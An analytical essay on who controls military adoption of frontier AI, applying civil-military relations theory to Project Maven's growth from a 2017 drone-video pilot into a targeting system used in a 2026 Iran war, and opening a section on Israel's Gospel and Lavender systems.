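# Who decides whether and how the military adopts frontier AI: elected officials, appointees, the security bureaucracy or the labs

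## The question and the research that bears on it

Military adoption of artificial intelligence is the process by which armed forces try out AI systems, buy them and come to rely on them in operations. The newest of these systems run on frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models, which a few private labs build. Many are decision-support systems, which sort data, propose targets or recommend actions while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated it.

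In democracies, the principle of civilian control holds that civilians with political authority, not soldiers, decide on the use and shape of military force. Scholars have argued since the 1950s about how well the principle holds up, and nearly all of that work concerns politicians and officers. Frontier AI also involves companies whose managers have their own views about how customers use the product. In 2026, for example, the lab Anthropic and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) fell out over which military uses of its models the company could forbid.

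### Authority on paper

The American line of authority looks short. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies, maintain a navy and make rules for both, and it makes the president, a civilian, commander-in-chief. Congress influences military AI mostly through funding and the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. The secretary of defense, whose office Congress created in 1947, reports to the president. Under the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, orders to fight run from the president through the secretary to the combatant commanders, who direct operations in a region or in a field such as cyberspace. The Army, Navy, Air Force and other services are outside that line, and they recruit, train and equip the forces the commanders use.

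Different officials control the purchase of an AI system and its use in the field. A program office in a service or agency turns a need into specifications, and a contracting officer signs the deal with the supplier. A commander decides who uses the system, for what, and with how much review. Nobody below the secretary has authority over both purchase and use, with a few exceptions such as Special Operations Command, which has its own buying powers.

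Suppose Congress wants a person to check every target that a model proposes. It can require this in the NDAA or withhold funds. The president can order it, or the defense secretary's office can issue a policy, as it did with Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. But a program manager then decides whether the analyst's screen shows the evidence behind a proposal or only a score, and a commander decides how many proposals the analyst must review in a shift. Either decision can reduce the required check to a formality, and hardly anyone outside the department will hear of it.

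Political appointees, including the secretary of defense, are a third group in a question that people often frame as elected officials against the security bureaucracy. Elected officials are the president and members of Congress (elsewhere, parliament and the ministers answerable to it). The security bureaucracy consists of the career civil servants, uniformed officers and intelligence staff who stay when governments change. Appointees owe their jobs to an elected leader, but no voter chose them. Glennon (2014), in *National Security and Double Government*, puts them at 247 of the 668,000 civilians in the Defense Department and related agencies in 2004. When a secretary overrules the generals, that counts as civilian control by definition, even if most of Congress would have sided with the generals.

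The pairing also leaves out the labs and the contractors that build the labs' models into military software. Glennon cites a *Washington Post* count, made before frontier AI, of almost 2,000 companies supporting classified national security work. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes American government as nested delegation, from the public to the government and from the government to the military, which leaves no place for companies. An officer who dislikes a lawful order can obey or resign, whereas a company can decline the sale, sell on conditions or change the product later, unless the government uses compulsory powers. The decision-makers to look for are therefore elected officials, political appointees, the security bureaucracy and the labs.

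### How civilians control soldiers

The underlying problem, as the political scientist Peter Feaver described it in *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996), is that a society wants armed forces strong enough to do whatever civilians ask and obedient enough to do only what civilians authorize.

Samuel Huntington's solution, in *The Soldier and the State* (1957), was objective control. Politicians choose the ends and leave officers alone within a military sphere. In exchange, the officers, whose professional code includes obedience, stay out of politics. The alternative, subjective control, draws officers into politics and, Huntington thought, makes them worse at fighting. Applied to AI, objective control would have the secretary tell the Army what it must be able to do, while the Army picked the model, the tests and the settings. But settings that look technical can also be policy choices.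 For example, how sure a model must be before it proposes a target determines how many people are wrongly put on the target list.

Huntington's historical predictions have also done poorly. He expected a liberal society facing a grave threat to have strained relations with its officers unless it grew more conservative. By that reasoning, the strain should have eased after 1991. *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military* (Sulmasy and Yoo, 2007) cites a study by Michael Desch that instead found few serious problems in the Cold War after President Truman fired General MacArthur, and more frequent conflict after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* reports Feaver's related finding that, by many of Huntington's own indicators, American civilians never adopted objective control during the Cold War.

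Eliot Cohen attacked the idea itself in *Supreme Command* (2002), a study of Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion. All four questioned their generals constantly, on details as well as strategy, and sometimes replaced them. Cohen called this an unequal dialogue, in which both sides speak frankly and the civilian has the last word. Because he chose celebrated leaders on the winning side, we can learn little from his cases about how often such questioning goes wrong. His standard is still demanding for AI. A secretary who meets it would ask what data the developers used to measure the error rate and what happened in the last exercise, and would know enough to notice an evasive answer. Most officials probably fall short of this even without AI. In *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* (2021), Feaver and Kohn complain that senior officers support civilian control in principle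 but have given little thought to how it works.

Feaver's own theory, in *Armed Servants* (2003), does not take military obedience for granted. It is a principal-agent model, in which one party (the principal) delegates to another (the agent) that knows more and may want something else. Civilians are the principal and the military is the agent. Feaver borrows the word "shirking" from economics to describe what officers do when they leak a plan in order to kill it, carry out an order slowly, inflate the estimate of what an order would require, or arrange matters so that civilians have only one option. One of his examples is the force structure after Vietnam. The military came to rely so heavily on reserves that a president could hardly fight abroad without mobilizing them, and so without first building public support for the war.

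As Sulmasy and Yoo restate the condition, an agent departs from instructions when

gain > chance of detection × chance of punishment if detected × cost of the punishment.

In an example with invented numbers, a program office has instructions to test a targeting aid for errors around schools and hospitals before fielding it. Skipping the test would get the tool to commanders six months sooner, which the office values at 10. Punishment would mean a loss of 50, and overseers punish half of the violations they detect. The expected loss from skipping the test is then 25 times the chance of detection, so the office obeys as long as that chance stays above 0.4.

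Detection has two parts. An overseer has to see the record, and then has to understand from it that something went wrong. Secrecy lowers the odds of seeing it, and technical complexity lowers the odds of understanding it. If the two are independent, they multiply:

| Program | Overseer sees the record | Overseer understands it | Chance of detection | Expected cost | Office's choice (gain = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
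| Open, familiar technology | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 18 | obeys |
| Secret, familiar technology | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 11.25 | obeys, barely |
| Open, opaque technology | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 8 | skips the test |
| Secret, opaque technology | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 5 | skips the test |

Complexity leads the office to depart here and secrecy does not, but only because of the numbers chosen. The multiplication matters more. In the bottom row, even if overseers punished every departure they found, the expected penalty would rise only to 10, equal to the gain.

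Both effects are plausible with frontier AI. Only cleared staff can read the records of a classified program, which excludes most reporters and academics and many congressional aides. A reader with clearance may find, for example, a reported accuracy of 92 percent, but not learn which images the testers used or whether the supplier has updated the model since.

Civilians have two broad ways to increase detection. "Police patrols" are inspections they carry out themselves, such as hearings, investigations and budget reviews. "Fire alarms" are third parties who raise a complaint, such as the press or think tanks. Patrols take more resources, while alarms depend on outsiders who can see the problem. Fewer outsiders can see into the military than into most agencies. Yoo (2009) notes that the basic provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that makes most agencies publish proposed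 rules and take comments, do not cover the armed forces. A lab might serve as an alarm if it could see how the military used its model, but it may be unable to see any of that use on a classified network.

Technology can also help civilians oversee the military. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, argued that when civilians get better means of monitoring operations, officers who feel they are losing autonomy turn to tacit bargaining over how many resources the president commits. AI software can log every query and recommendation, which would make it easier to audit than a staff officer's judgment, but someone still has to read the logs and understand them.

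A principal must be able to punish as well as monitor. Civilians monitored the 1999 Kosovo campaign closely, even picking individual bombing targets. Sulmasy and Yoo argue that military resistance flourished through the 1990s anyway because President Clinton was too weak politically to discipline a figure like General Colin Powell. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compare Powell's defeat of Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly with MacArthur's defiance of Truman to examine when civilians do punish. The same applies to suppliers. If only two or three labs can build the model that the Pentagon wants, each lab knows that dropping it would hurt the Pentagon too.

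The theory has limits that bear on AI. It works best with one principal, and the United States has at least two. Deborah Avant has argued that British civilians control their military more tightly because parliament merges the executive and the legislature, whereas American officers can play Congress against the president. *Principled Agents* (2017) adds the culture of each service, since the Marines and the Air Force, for example, are different agents. The word "shirking" is also a problem, because the model can't distinguish shirking from defending the law. Sulmasy and Yoo's leading example is the military lawyers who resisted the Bush administration's plans to try terrorism suspects before special commissions. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) the Supreme Court held that those commissions violated the Geneva Conventions, which in its view Congress had written into the governing statute. The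 lawyers were defying the president's appointees and defending the law as the Court read it. An officer or an engineer who balks at an order about AI may be doing the same.

### Who shapes the decision before it is made

Feaver's model starts from an instruction, and research on bureaucratic politics explains where that instruction comes from. It treats government decisions as the result of bargaining among officials whose policy views reflect the offices they hold. The classic statement is *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison 1968), which sets out three ways to explain what a government does: as the rational choice of a single actor, as the output of organizations following their routines, or as the outcome of bargaining among "players in positions". The players include chiefs such as the president and cabinet secretaries, their staffs, each department's appointees and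 permanent officials, and ad hoc players such as influential members of Congress, journalists and interest groups. Their bargaining often produces a result that none of them intended.

Allison also stressed that the channel through which an issue is decided determines who takes part. He noted that weapons buying goes through the annual budget process. A department that buys access to a commercial model as a service may use a faster channel with fewer participants, and on Allison's account that alone could change the result.

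In a 1972 article quoted by E-International Relations, Allison and Morton Halperin wrote that senior officials care most about the health of their organization, which depends on its influence, missions and capabilities. This implies that a service will welcome AI that makes its existing aircraft and ships more useful, and be slow to adopt AI that makes them unnecessary.

An episode from the Cuban missile crisis resembles the problem of decision support. In October 1962, when President Kennedy was weighing an air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, the Air Force had them classified as mobile. Because they might move before the bombers arrived, the commander would not guarantee that a limited strike would destroy them all, and by the end of that week the limited strike was no longer a serious option. The following week, civilian experts found that the missiles were not in fact mobile. Without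 anyone disobeying orders, a technical label that the president had no particular reason to question had narrowed his options.

Stephen Krasner tells this story too, but he thinks it proves much less than Allison believed. In *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), he argues that the president chooses most of the important players and sets the rules they play by. Department heads share the president's values to begin with, and lose their jobs if they stray too far. The president also decides who gets a hearing and whose budget grows. Krasner concedes that bureaucracies sometimes make policy by themselves, but only where the president is not paying attention, and the president chooses what to pay attention to. He checks this argument against Allison's evidence. Allison had blamed a ten-day delay in a spy flight over western Cuba on a turf fight between the CIA and the Air Force, but Krasner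 finds that engine failure and bad weather account for half of it. The players also did not take the positions their offices would predict, since the secretary of defense began as one of the doves.

Krasner's deeper worry is that if the bureaucracy decides, elections are pointless and no leader can be blamed for anything. This is a good reason to distrust any official who explains an AI program by saying it was already under way.

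Krasner concedes, though, that presidents have less control over how their decisions are carried out. Kennedy followed the naval blockade of Cuba hour by hour and ordered the Navy to pull its line in from 800 miles to 500, to give the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev more time. The Navy apparently did not do so promptly. It was also forcing Soviet submarines to the surface before Kennedy knew of any contact. He could not control the blockade even though he gave it nearly all of his time, so a president who spends an hour a month on AI will not control how an analyst in a command center uses a model.

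Twenty years later Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, criticized the logic of the bargaining model. They asked why a president would bargain with people he can fire, and found two possible reasons. Subordinates may have friends outside the executive branch, chiefly in Congress, who can make trouble, or they may know things that the president does not. But an official who knows more than the president would be foolish to bargain openly, since that would alert the president that something was up. Such officials have the most influence when the president does not realize that he is ignorant, and they then affect which problems he hears about, which options he sees and how others carry out his choice. Bendor and Hammond also fault Allison for saying almost nothing about hierarchy, which determines which disputes reach the top, and for including so many variables that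 the model is almost impossible to disprove.

These objections seem right to me-too-general theories of bargaining, and they narrow the search usefully.

Most of the influence over military AI is more likely to come from choosing which options to list, how to word a specification and which test results reach senior officials than from open bargaining between the president and the generals.

### Double government

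Glennon makes a much larger claim, which he borrows from the Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot. In 1867, Bagehot wrote that Britain had "dignified" institutions, such as the monarchy, that kept the public's loyalty, and "efficient" ones, such as the cabinet, that governed. Glennon argues that American national security now works the same way. Congress, the courts and even the president supply the legitimacy, while several hundred officials at the top of the military, intelligence, diplomatic and law enforcement agencies make most of the key decisions. He attributes this to incentives rather than a plot, since these officials know more, move faster and don't lose their jobs for being too tough.

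His main evidence is the continuity between George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Obama campaigned against much of Bush's security policy and then kept most of it, including the prison at Guantánamo, broad surveillance and the CIA's covert programs. Drone strikes in Pakistan rose to six times the number under Bush. Many of the same people stayed on in senior posts.

The continuity is real, but it has other possible explanations. Obama may have changed his mind once he read the intelligence, or feared the blame for an attack. He ended the CIA's harsh interrogation program, which suggests he could change policies when he cared enough to. He also chose to keep Robert Gates as secretary of defense, so Krasner could cite the case as support for his own view. *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government* finds the theory only partly correct, for the similar reason that the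 White House led policy on Iran, Israel and Cuba.

Glennon himself holds, in the Cato Institute's *National Security and the Image of Public Harmony*, that the appearance of harmony between elected officials and the security bureaucracy collapsed in the Trump years. The title of Dickinson (2025), *Protecting the U.S. National Security State from a Rogue President*, shows that by January 2025 there was also the opposite fear, that a president could threaten the bureaucracy. If double government applies to AI, programs and rules should change little under a new president, whatever the candidates promised, and this can be checked.

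### Who makes a military adopt something new

None of these theories was built to explain new technology. Three books on military innovation were, and they disagree about who drives it.

Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), argues that armed forces left to themselves prefer what they already do. He says they change when civilians come to fear a rival and step in, often with the help of a maverick officer. His best-known case is Britain in the late 1930s, where ministers pushed the Royal Air Force to favor fighters over the bombers its leaders wanted. For AI, his theory implies that presidents and defense secretaries will push the military to adopt it faster when they fear China, and that the services will resist whatever upsets their doctrine.

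Stephen Rosen reads the British case differently. *Winning the Next War* (1991) stresses that RAF officers had been working on air defense since the First World War, so ministers sped up work already under way. Rosen argues that peacetime innovation comes from respected senior officers who have a new idea of how to win and who open a promotion path for younger officers committed to it. The US Navy's aviators rose this way between the wars, with some help from Congress, which in 1926 reserved command of aircraft carriers for officers qualified in aviation. If Rosen is right, an order from the secretary can produce purchases and announcements, but AI will change how a service fights only once officers can become generals or admirals through their skill with it, which takes many years.

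Michael Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on its cost per unit, whether it has commercial uses, and how much an organization must change to use it well. Expensive innovations spread slowly, and those that require major organizational change spread slowest among old, successful organizations with a fixed idea of their task. Frontier AI models are very expensive to train, but the labs and their investors bear most of that cost, and a military can buy access for comparatively little. Horowitz's theory therefore implies that many armed forces will acquire the tools quickly but few will reorganize around them.

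The three accounts can all be partly true of one program, since a secretary may start it out of fear but need a generation of officers to finish it. The relevant evidence is different for each account: the date and author of the first order for Posen, promotion lists for Rosen, and budgets and organizational changes for Horowitz.

### Five questions for every case

The theories place power at different stages of adoption, so a single answer to who "decided" would leave out most of what matters. Five narrower questions apply to every case, from targeting software to nuclear launch.

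1. Who started it? The answer may be a president, an appointee with a deadline, an officer with a problem or a company with a product. Posen and Rosen give opposite forecasts here.
2. Who could have stopped it? This takes formal authority and also knowledge that arrives in time. A committee that learns of a system after commanders depend on it has the authority and little else.
3. Who set the terms of use? The terms may sit in a statute, a directive, a contract or the default settings of the software. A lab has most of its influence here, through the uses it refuses to permit.
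4. Who paid? Congress can refuse an appropriation, but it has less of a hold when a department moves money between accounts, or when private investors have already financed the model.
5. Who could check afterwards? Feaver's condition turns on this. The person has to be able to get the record, understand it and make someone answer for what it shows.

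## Project Maven: from a 2017 pilot to a standard military system

Project Maven brought modern machine learning into American combat operations. It started in 2017 with software for detecting vehicles and people in drone video. Its main product today is Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by Palantir. American forces used it in the 2026 war against Iran to help find and strike thousands of targets. Political appointees signed the main orders, but much of the change in the software's purpose happened between those orders.

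### A colonel's idea and a deputy secretary's signature

Project Maven was the idea of Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel working at the Pentagon who wanted AI to process the drone video that was overwhelming human analysts. Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work liked the idea and asked for a demonstration, so one of Cukor's colleagues paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage. Work was impressed that the model could put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) gives this account, drawing on more than 200 interviews with insiders and opponents, and Kraus (2026) summarizes it in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*.

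Work, an Obama appointee who had stayed on under President Trump, signed the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), on April 26, 2017. He argued that the department had to "move much faster" to keep its advantages over increasingly capable rivals. He told the team to start by automating part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS), and to deliver in 90-day sprints. The undersecretary for intelligence would oversee the team, with a steering group from the Joint Staff, the services and the general counsel's office, and the team would report to Work every month. He sent the memo to the Pentagon's legislative affairs office but to nobody in Congress, which is normal for an internal order. Breaking Defense (2017) published the text the same month.

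According to Allen (2017), the team started with six people, none of them AI experts, and the project cost about $70 million. Outside experts had advised the department to begin with a problem where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous, and counting cars in video fit that description. Cukor said in an article on the Department of War website that the immediate focus was 38 classes of objects. People labeled more than 150,000 images by hand to train the algorithms. The first algorithms reached analysts in December, about six months after the project received its funding.

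Allen reported strong praise from users, but was writing within weeks of the first deployment, so Manson's later, less favorable account is probably closer to the truth. Manson reports that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. It later helped them occasionally, for instance by detecting a person hiding in bushes during a raid, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. At this stage, the operators had the most practical power to stop Maven because they could disconnect it.

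### Google leaves and Palantir takes over

Google signed a contract in September 2017 to supply AI tools for the drone footage, and journalists revealed the deal the following March. The Intercept (2018) reported that several thousand employees then signed a letter saying Google should not be in the business of war, and that nearly a dozen resigned. On June 1, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

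The protest changed Google's policy much more than it changed Maven. Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ran out. Another company then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and ended the work. Microsoft and Amazon were willing to take Google's place. One member of the Maven team later blamed Google's resistance for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, arguing that better software would have prevented it. Nobody can test that claim, but keeping AI out of a military also has consequences.

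In Feaver's terms, the employees were a fire alarm. Soon after their protest, the program became exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests, so reporters lost one way of finding further problems. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the protest led to the exemption. Google's staff had less influence in 2026, when the company agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Fortune (2026) reported that management held firm although close to 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal.

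Palantir gained the most after 2018. Cukor had helped bring its data software to American forces in Afghanistan in 2011. He now wanted a single screen for Maven's video, maps and detections, which early users had been viewing in whatever program they already had. Several organizations worked on prototypes, and Palantir's largely won and became Maven Smart System. Palantir is an integrator rather than a frontier lab, because it builds the platform that other companies' models fit into. One insider told Manson that Maven "brought Palantir back to life" when its Pentagon business seemed to be winding down.

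### From watching video to choosing targets

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing Maven for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps used it to find Russian targets and passed their locations to Ukrainian forces. The corps called them "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia. It shared 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. General Chris Donahue, who expanded this work as the corps commander, later agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system.

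In his memo, Work foresaw similar technology in other areas of intelligence, but he did not mention choosing targets for strikes. An officer who had a war to support began using the technology for that purpose, and other commands did the same once it seemed to work.

The main formal decision about Maven in 2022 was to divide it between two agencies. The Biden administration gave the computer-vision models to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite imagery, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the Palantir licenses. Congress appears to have slowed the transition, according to an official's complaint reported that October in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022). The delay affected which agencies ran the program, but troops kept using the software. The NGA's new director in 2022 had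 been a pointed skeptic of Maven, but he was fully in favor within a few years of running much of it, as the bureaucratic politics school would have predicted.

### How Maven Smart System works

The fullest public description is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank whose authors also saw unpublished Palantir documents. From sensor to strike, the steps are roughly these:

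1. Drones, satellites, radars and intercepted signals feed data into one shared map. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst checks the label and, with a few clicks, nominates the object by moving it into a targeting workflow.
4. The software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike the target, taking account of time, distance and fuel.
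5. A person chooses an option, orders the strike and watches the sensor feeds for the result.

A person therefore approves at least twice, once for the label and once for the strike. How carefully each approval is made depends on the pace of work. One officer described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Working at that speed makes automation bias more likely, which is the tendency to go along with a machine when other evidence should have prompted doubt.

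Maven makes targeting much faster. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people. CSIS also says Maven speeds up decisions without reducing the quality of judgment, but it gives no error rates to support this.

Claude, Anthropic's frontier model, works mainly with text. Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform connects large language models to Maven, so users can ask questions in plain English, search uploaded documents and build assistants that draw on their command's information. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that such models can process thousands of computer-vision detections, look for patterns over time and help develop courses of action. An anonymous NGA official told her that the models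 make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir that began in November 2024. Claude was the only frontier model in Maven when the Iran war started. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reported that Anthropic's policy for government customers allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence but required humans to make any decision about a target. At least three parties set terms for the same software: Palantir through its design, Anthropic through its policy, and commanders through their procedures.

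### The contracts and the 2026 order

The sums below come from Allen, CSIS, the trade publication DefenseScoop and Tom's Hardware. The contract figures are ceilings on what the Pentagon may order, not amounts it has spent.

| Date | Decision | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Original project under Work's memo | about $70 million |
| May 2024 | Five-year Palantir contract for Maven Smart System | up to $480 million |
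| May 2025 | Higher ceiling on that contract, through 2029 | up to nearly $1.3 billion |
| July 2025 | Army agreement that merges 75 Palantir contracts | up to $10 billion |
| 2026 | Budget request for fiscal 2027, for Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle management platform | $2.3 billion |

Congress controls the yearly appropriations that fund Maven's contracts, but it does not vote on the contract ceilings. Maven's budget is classified, so voters can't see what their representatives approved.

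On March 9, 2026, nine days into the Iran war, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the defense budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year plan. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes the four-page memo, in which Feinberg also moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Chief Digital and AI Office and future contracting to the Army. He promised rigorous testing and clear accountability. Most of the combatant commands said little or nothing when reporters asked, and the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security.

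Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought the main purpose was to make the services take responsibility for training and maintenance. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), she also said that Maven had grown so quickly because it had "very little structure", and that it was reaching matters Congress would want to oversee more closely. A budget line helps Congress do that, because members can see, question and cut it. But Congress got one for Maven only after commanders had come to depend on the system in a war.

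Use of Maven has kept growing. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that more than 100,000 people used it, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, now wants to extend this kind of data work to logistics and supply chains. The Marine Corps widened access after a larger licensing deal took effect on October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). NATO has had its own version in full operation since June 22 (Rozouvan, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*).

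### The Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Less than two weeks later, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reported that he did not name any system.

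Stanley did name Maven, which puts its role in the war on the record. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), he told a House Armed Services subcommittee on May 14 that Maven and a companion data platform had "enabled U.S. forces to strike upwards of 13,000 targets".

Stanley's statement gave members of Congress little information about how carefully people checked those targets. He said that the software had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and elsewhere that it had cut the time to synchronize targeting from weeks to hours. These may be different tasks, but neither figure shows how long a person looked at a target. He gave no error rate or count of civilian deaths, and he did not mention Claude. Members may have heard more in classified briefings.

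Most public information about Claude's role in the strikes comes from anonymous sources. On February 27, the day before the attack, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because the company would not drop its red lines on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *The Wall Street Journal* then reported that Central Command had used Claude in the strikes for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", as quoted in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites two sources who confirmed that the military had used Claude in the attack and was still using it. Three people told *The Washington Post* that Maven, with Claude inside it, was helping to find and prioritize targets in real time, according to The News' *Anthropic's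 AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026).

Others described a smaller role. A source who knew Claude's military functions told CBS News that it mainly sifted and summarized intelligence reports, and that people still directed the targeting. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said on the record that the department used Claude to synthesize documents and improve logistics, among other tasks. These accounts may be closer to the others than they seem, because a summary of the intelligence on a building can decide whether the building goes on the target list. It seems very likely that the military used Claude during the campaign, but it has not been established that Claude chose targets.

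The president's order allowed six months to phase out the model, so the military was not defying him by using it. The model was the only frontier model in the Pentagon's classified targeting software, and replacing it would reportedly take three months or longer. The president therefore had to fight the first weeks of a war with it, even though he wanted it gone.

One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). News reports citing American officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings, and CBS News could not verify whether Claude had any part in the strike. If old intelligence was the cause, better image recognition might not have helped, because software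 can identify a building correctly even when the record of its use is years out of date. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told *Newsweek* that such deaths often come from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI can speed up this type of error.

The pace alone does not prove that human approval was a formality. Giving each of 1,000 targets 30 minutes of one person's attention would take 500 hours, or about 42 people each working a 12-hour shift, which a large headquarters could supply. Planners had probably also prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. Better evidence would be how long reviewers spent on each proposal and how many they rejected, but neither Cooper nor Stanley gave those numbers.

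### Posen or Rosen?

Posen expects civilians who fear a rival to push a reluctant military into change, often with a maverick officer's help. Maven's founding largely fits this pattern. A civilian signed the order and cited foreign competition, and Cukor fits the description of a maverick (one early colleague called him "a psychopath ... in the best way"). Feinberg, another civilian, signed the 2026 order, and if Probasco is right that the services needed a push to take over training, that also fits Posen's account.

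Rosen would answer that an officer had the idea before any civilian approved it, and that officers in the 18th Airborne Corps worked out how to fight with the system. That argument fits the years from 2020 to 2022, when Maven changed most. The promotion record fits his theory less well. Donahue rose to four-star general, but a corps commander has good prospects anyway. Cukor ran Maven for more than four years and retired as a colonel, which would be surprising if the services were building a career path around AI.

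Rosen also thinks real innovation starts from a new idea of how to win, but Maven's users mostly had an idea of how to strike faster. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet the war went on. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told *Newsweek* that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. So far, Maven may only have made an old way of fighting faster, which would help explain why commanders took to it so readily.

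Posen's account better explains the two signed orders, and Rosen's better explains the years between them. Neither gives much of a role to a company like Palantir, which had worked with Cukor for years before Maven existed and whose product became the most publicly visible part of the program.

### Ordinary delegation, or a choice that nobody made

All of this can reasonably be seen as ordinary government. Work held a Senate-confirmed office, put his instructions in writing, included lawyers and the services in the steering group and required monthly reports. Administrations of both parties kept the program. Congress funded the Pentagon every year and has committees with access to classified budgets. In April 2025, Congress's auditors reported that the Pentagon's wider effort to link sensors and weapons, of which Maven is now a core part, still had no guiding framework. None of this was shirking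 by Feaver's definition, since no official seems to have departed from an instruction. Krasner would add that elected leaders had plenty of time to take an interest over three presidential terms.

The opposing case is that the software's purpose changed, and no published order shows that an elected official considered and approved the change. The department chose drone video in 2017 partly to avoid the harder ethical questions, as Allen wrote at the time. Five years later the program was finding targets for Ukraine, and in 2026 it helped American forces strike 1,000 targets in a day. The program has also become harder for outsiders to follow. The office that runs Maven took a new name this autumn, when the administration began calling all AI "Super Intelligence", and experts were soon asking it for information it used to publish, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier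 AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

Each step looks lawful, and the secrecy kept more from the public than from Congress. The stronger complaint is about timing. In 2020 a single corps was trying the system out for targeting, and Congress could have set conditions without taking anything away from troops in combat. When Stanley testified in May 2026, he told members that the question was no longer whether the technology worked but how to extend it to more than three million users. At a hearing on September 16, 2026, witnesses warned Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). By then the 18th Airborne Corps had been using Maven for about six years to find targets.

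## Israel's targeting systems in Gaza

An Israeli intelligence unit built the targeting systems reported as Gospel and Lavender, and the military leadership set the number of civilians that a strike could endanger. In published accounts, political leaders' main role was to occasionally approve the deadliest strikes. This public evidence from the Gaza war suggests that Israel's civilian leaders did not control military AI more tightly than American ones. Deborah Avant's argument about Britain, if it applies to Israel, would predict tighter control because Israel's government needs a majority in its parliament, the Knesset.

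### What the systems do

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other sites to strike, and Lavender rates people. Both are decision-support systems that use machine learning for a narrow purpose, so neither is frontier AI. An earlier Israeli system, Fire Factory, helps plan air strikes and was first used in combat in Gaza in 2021 (Sylvia, 2025).

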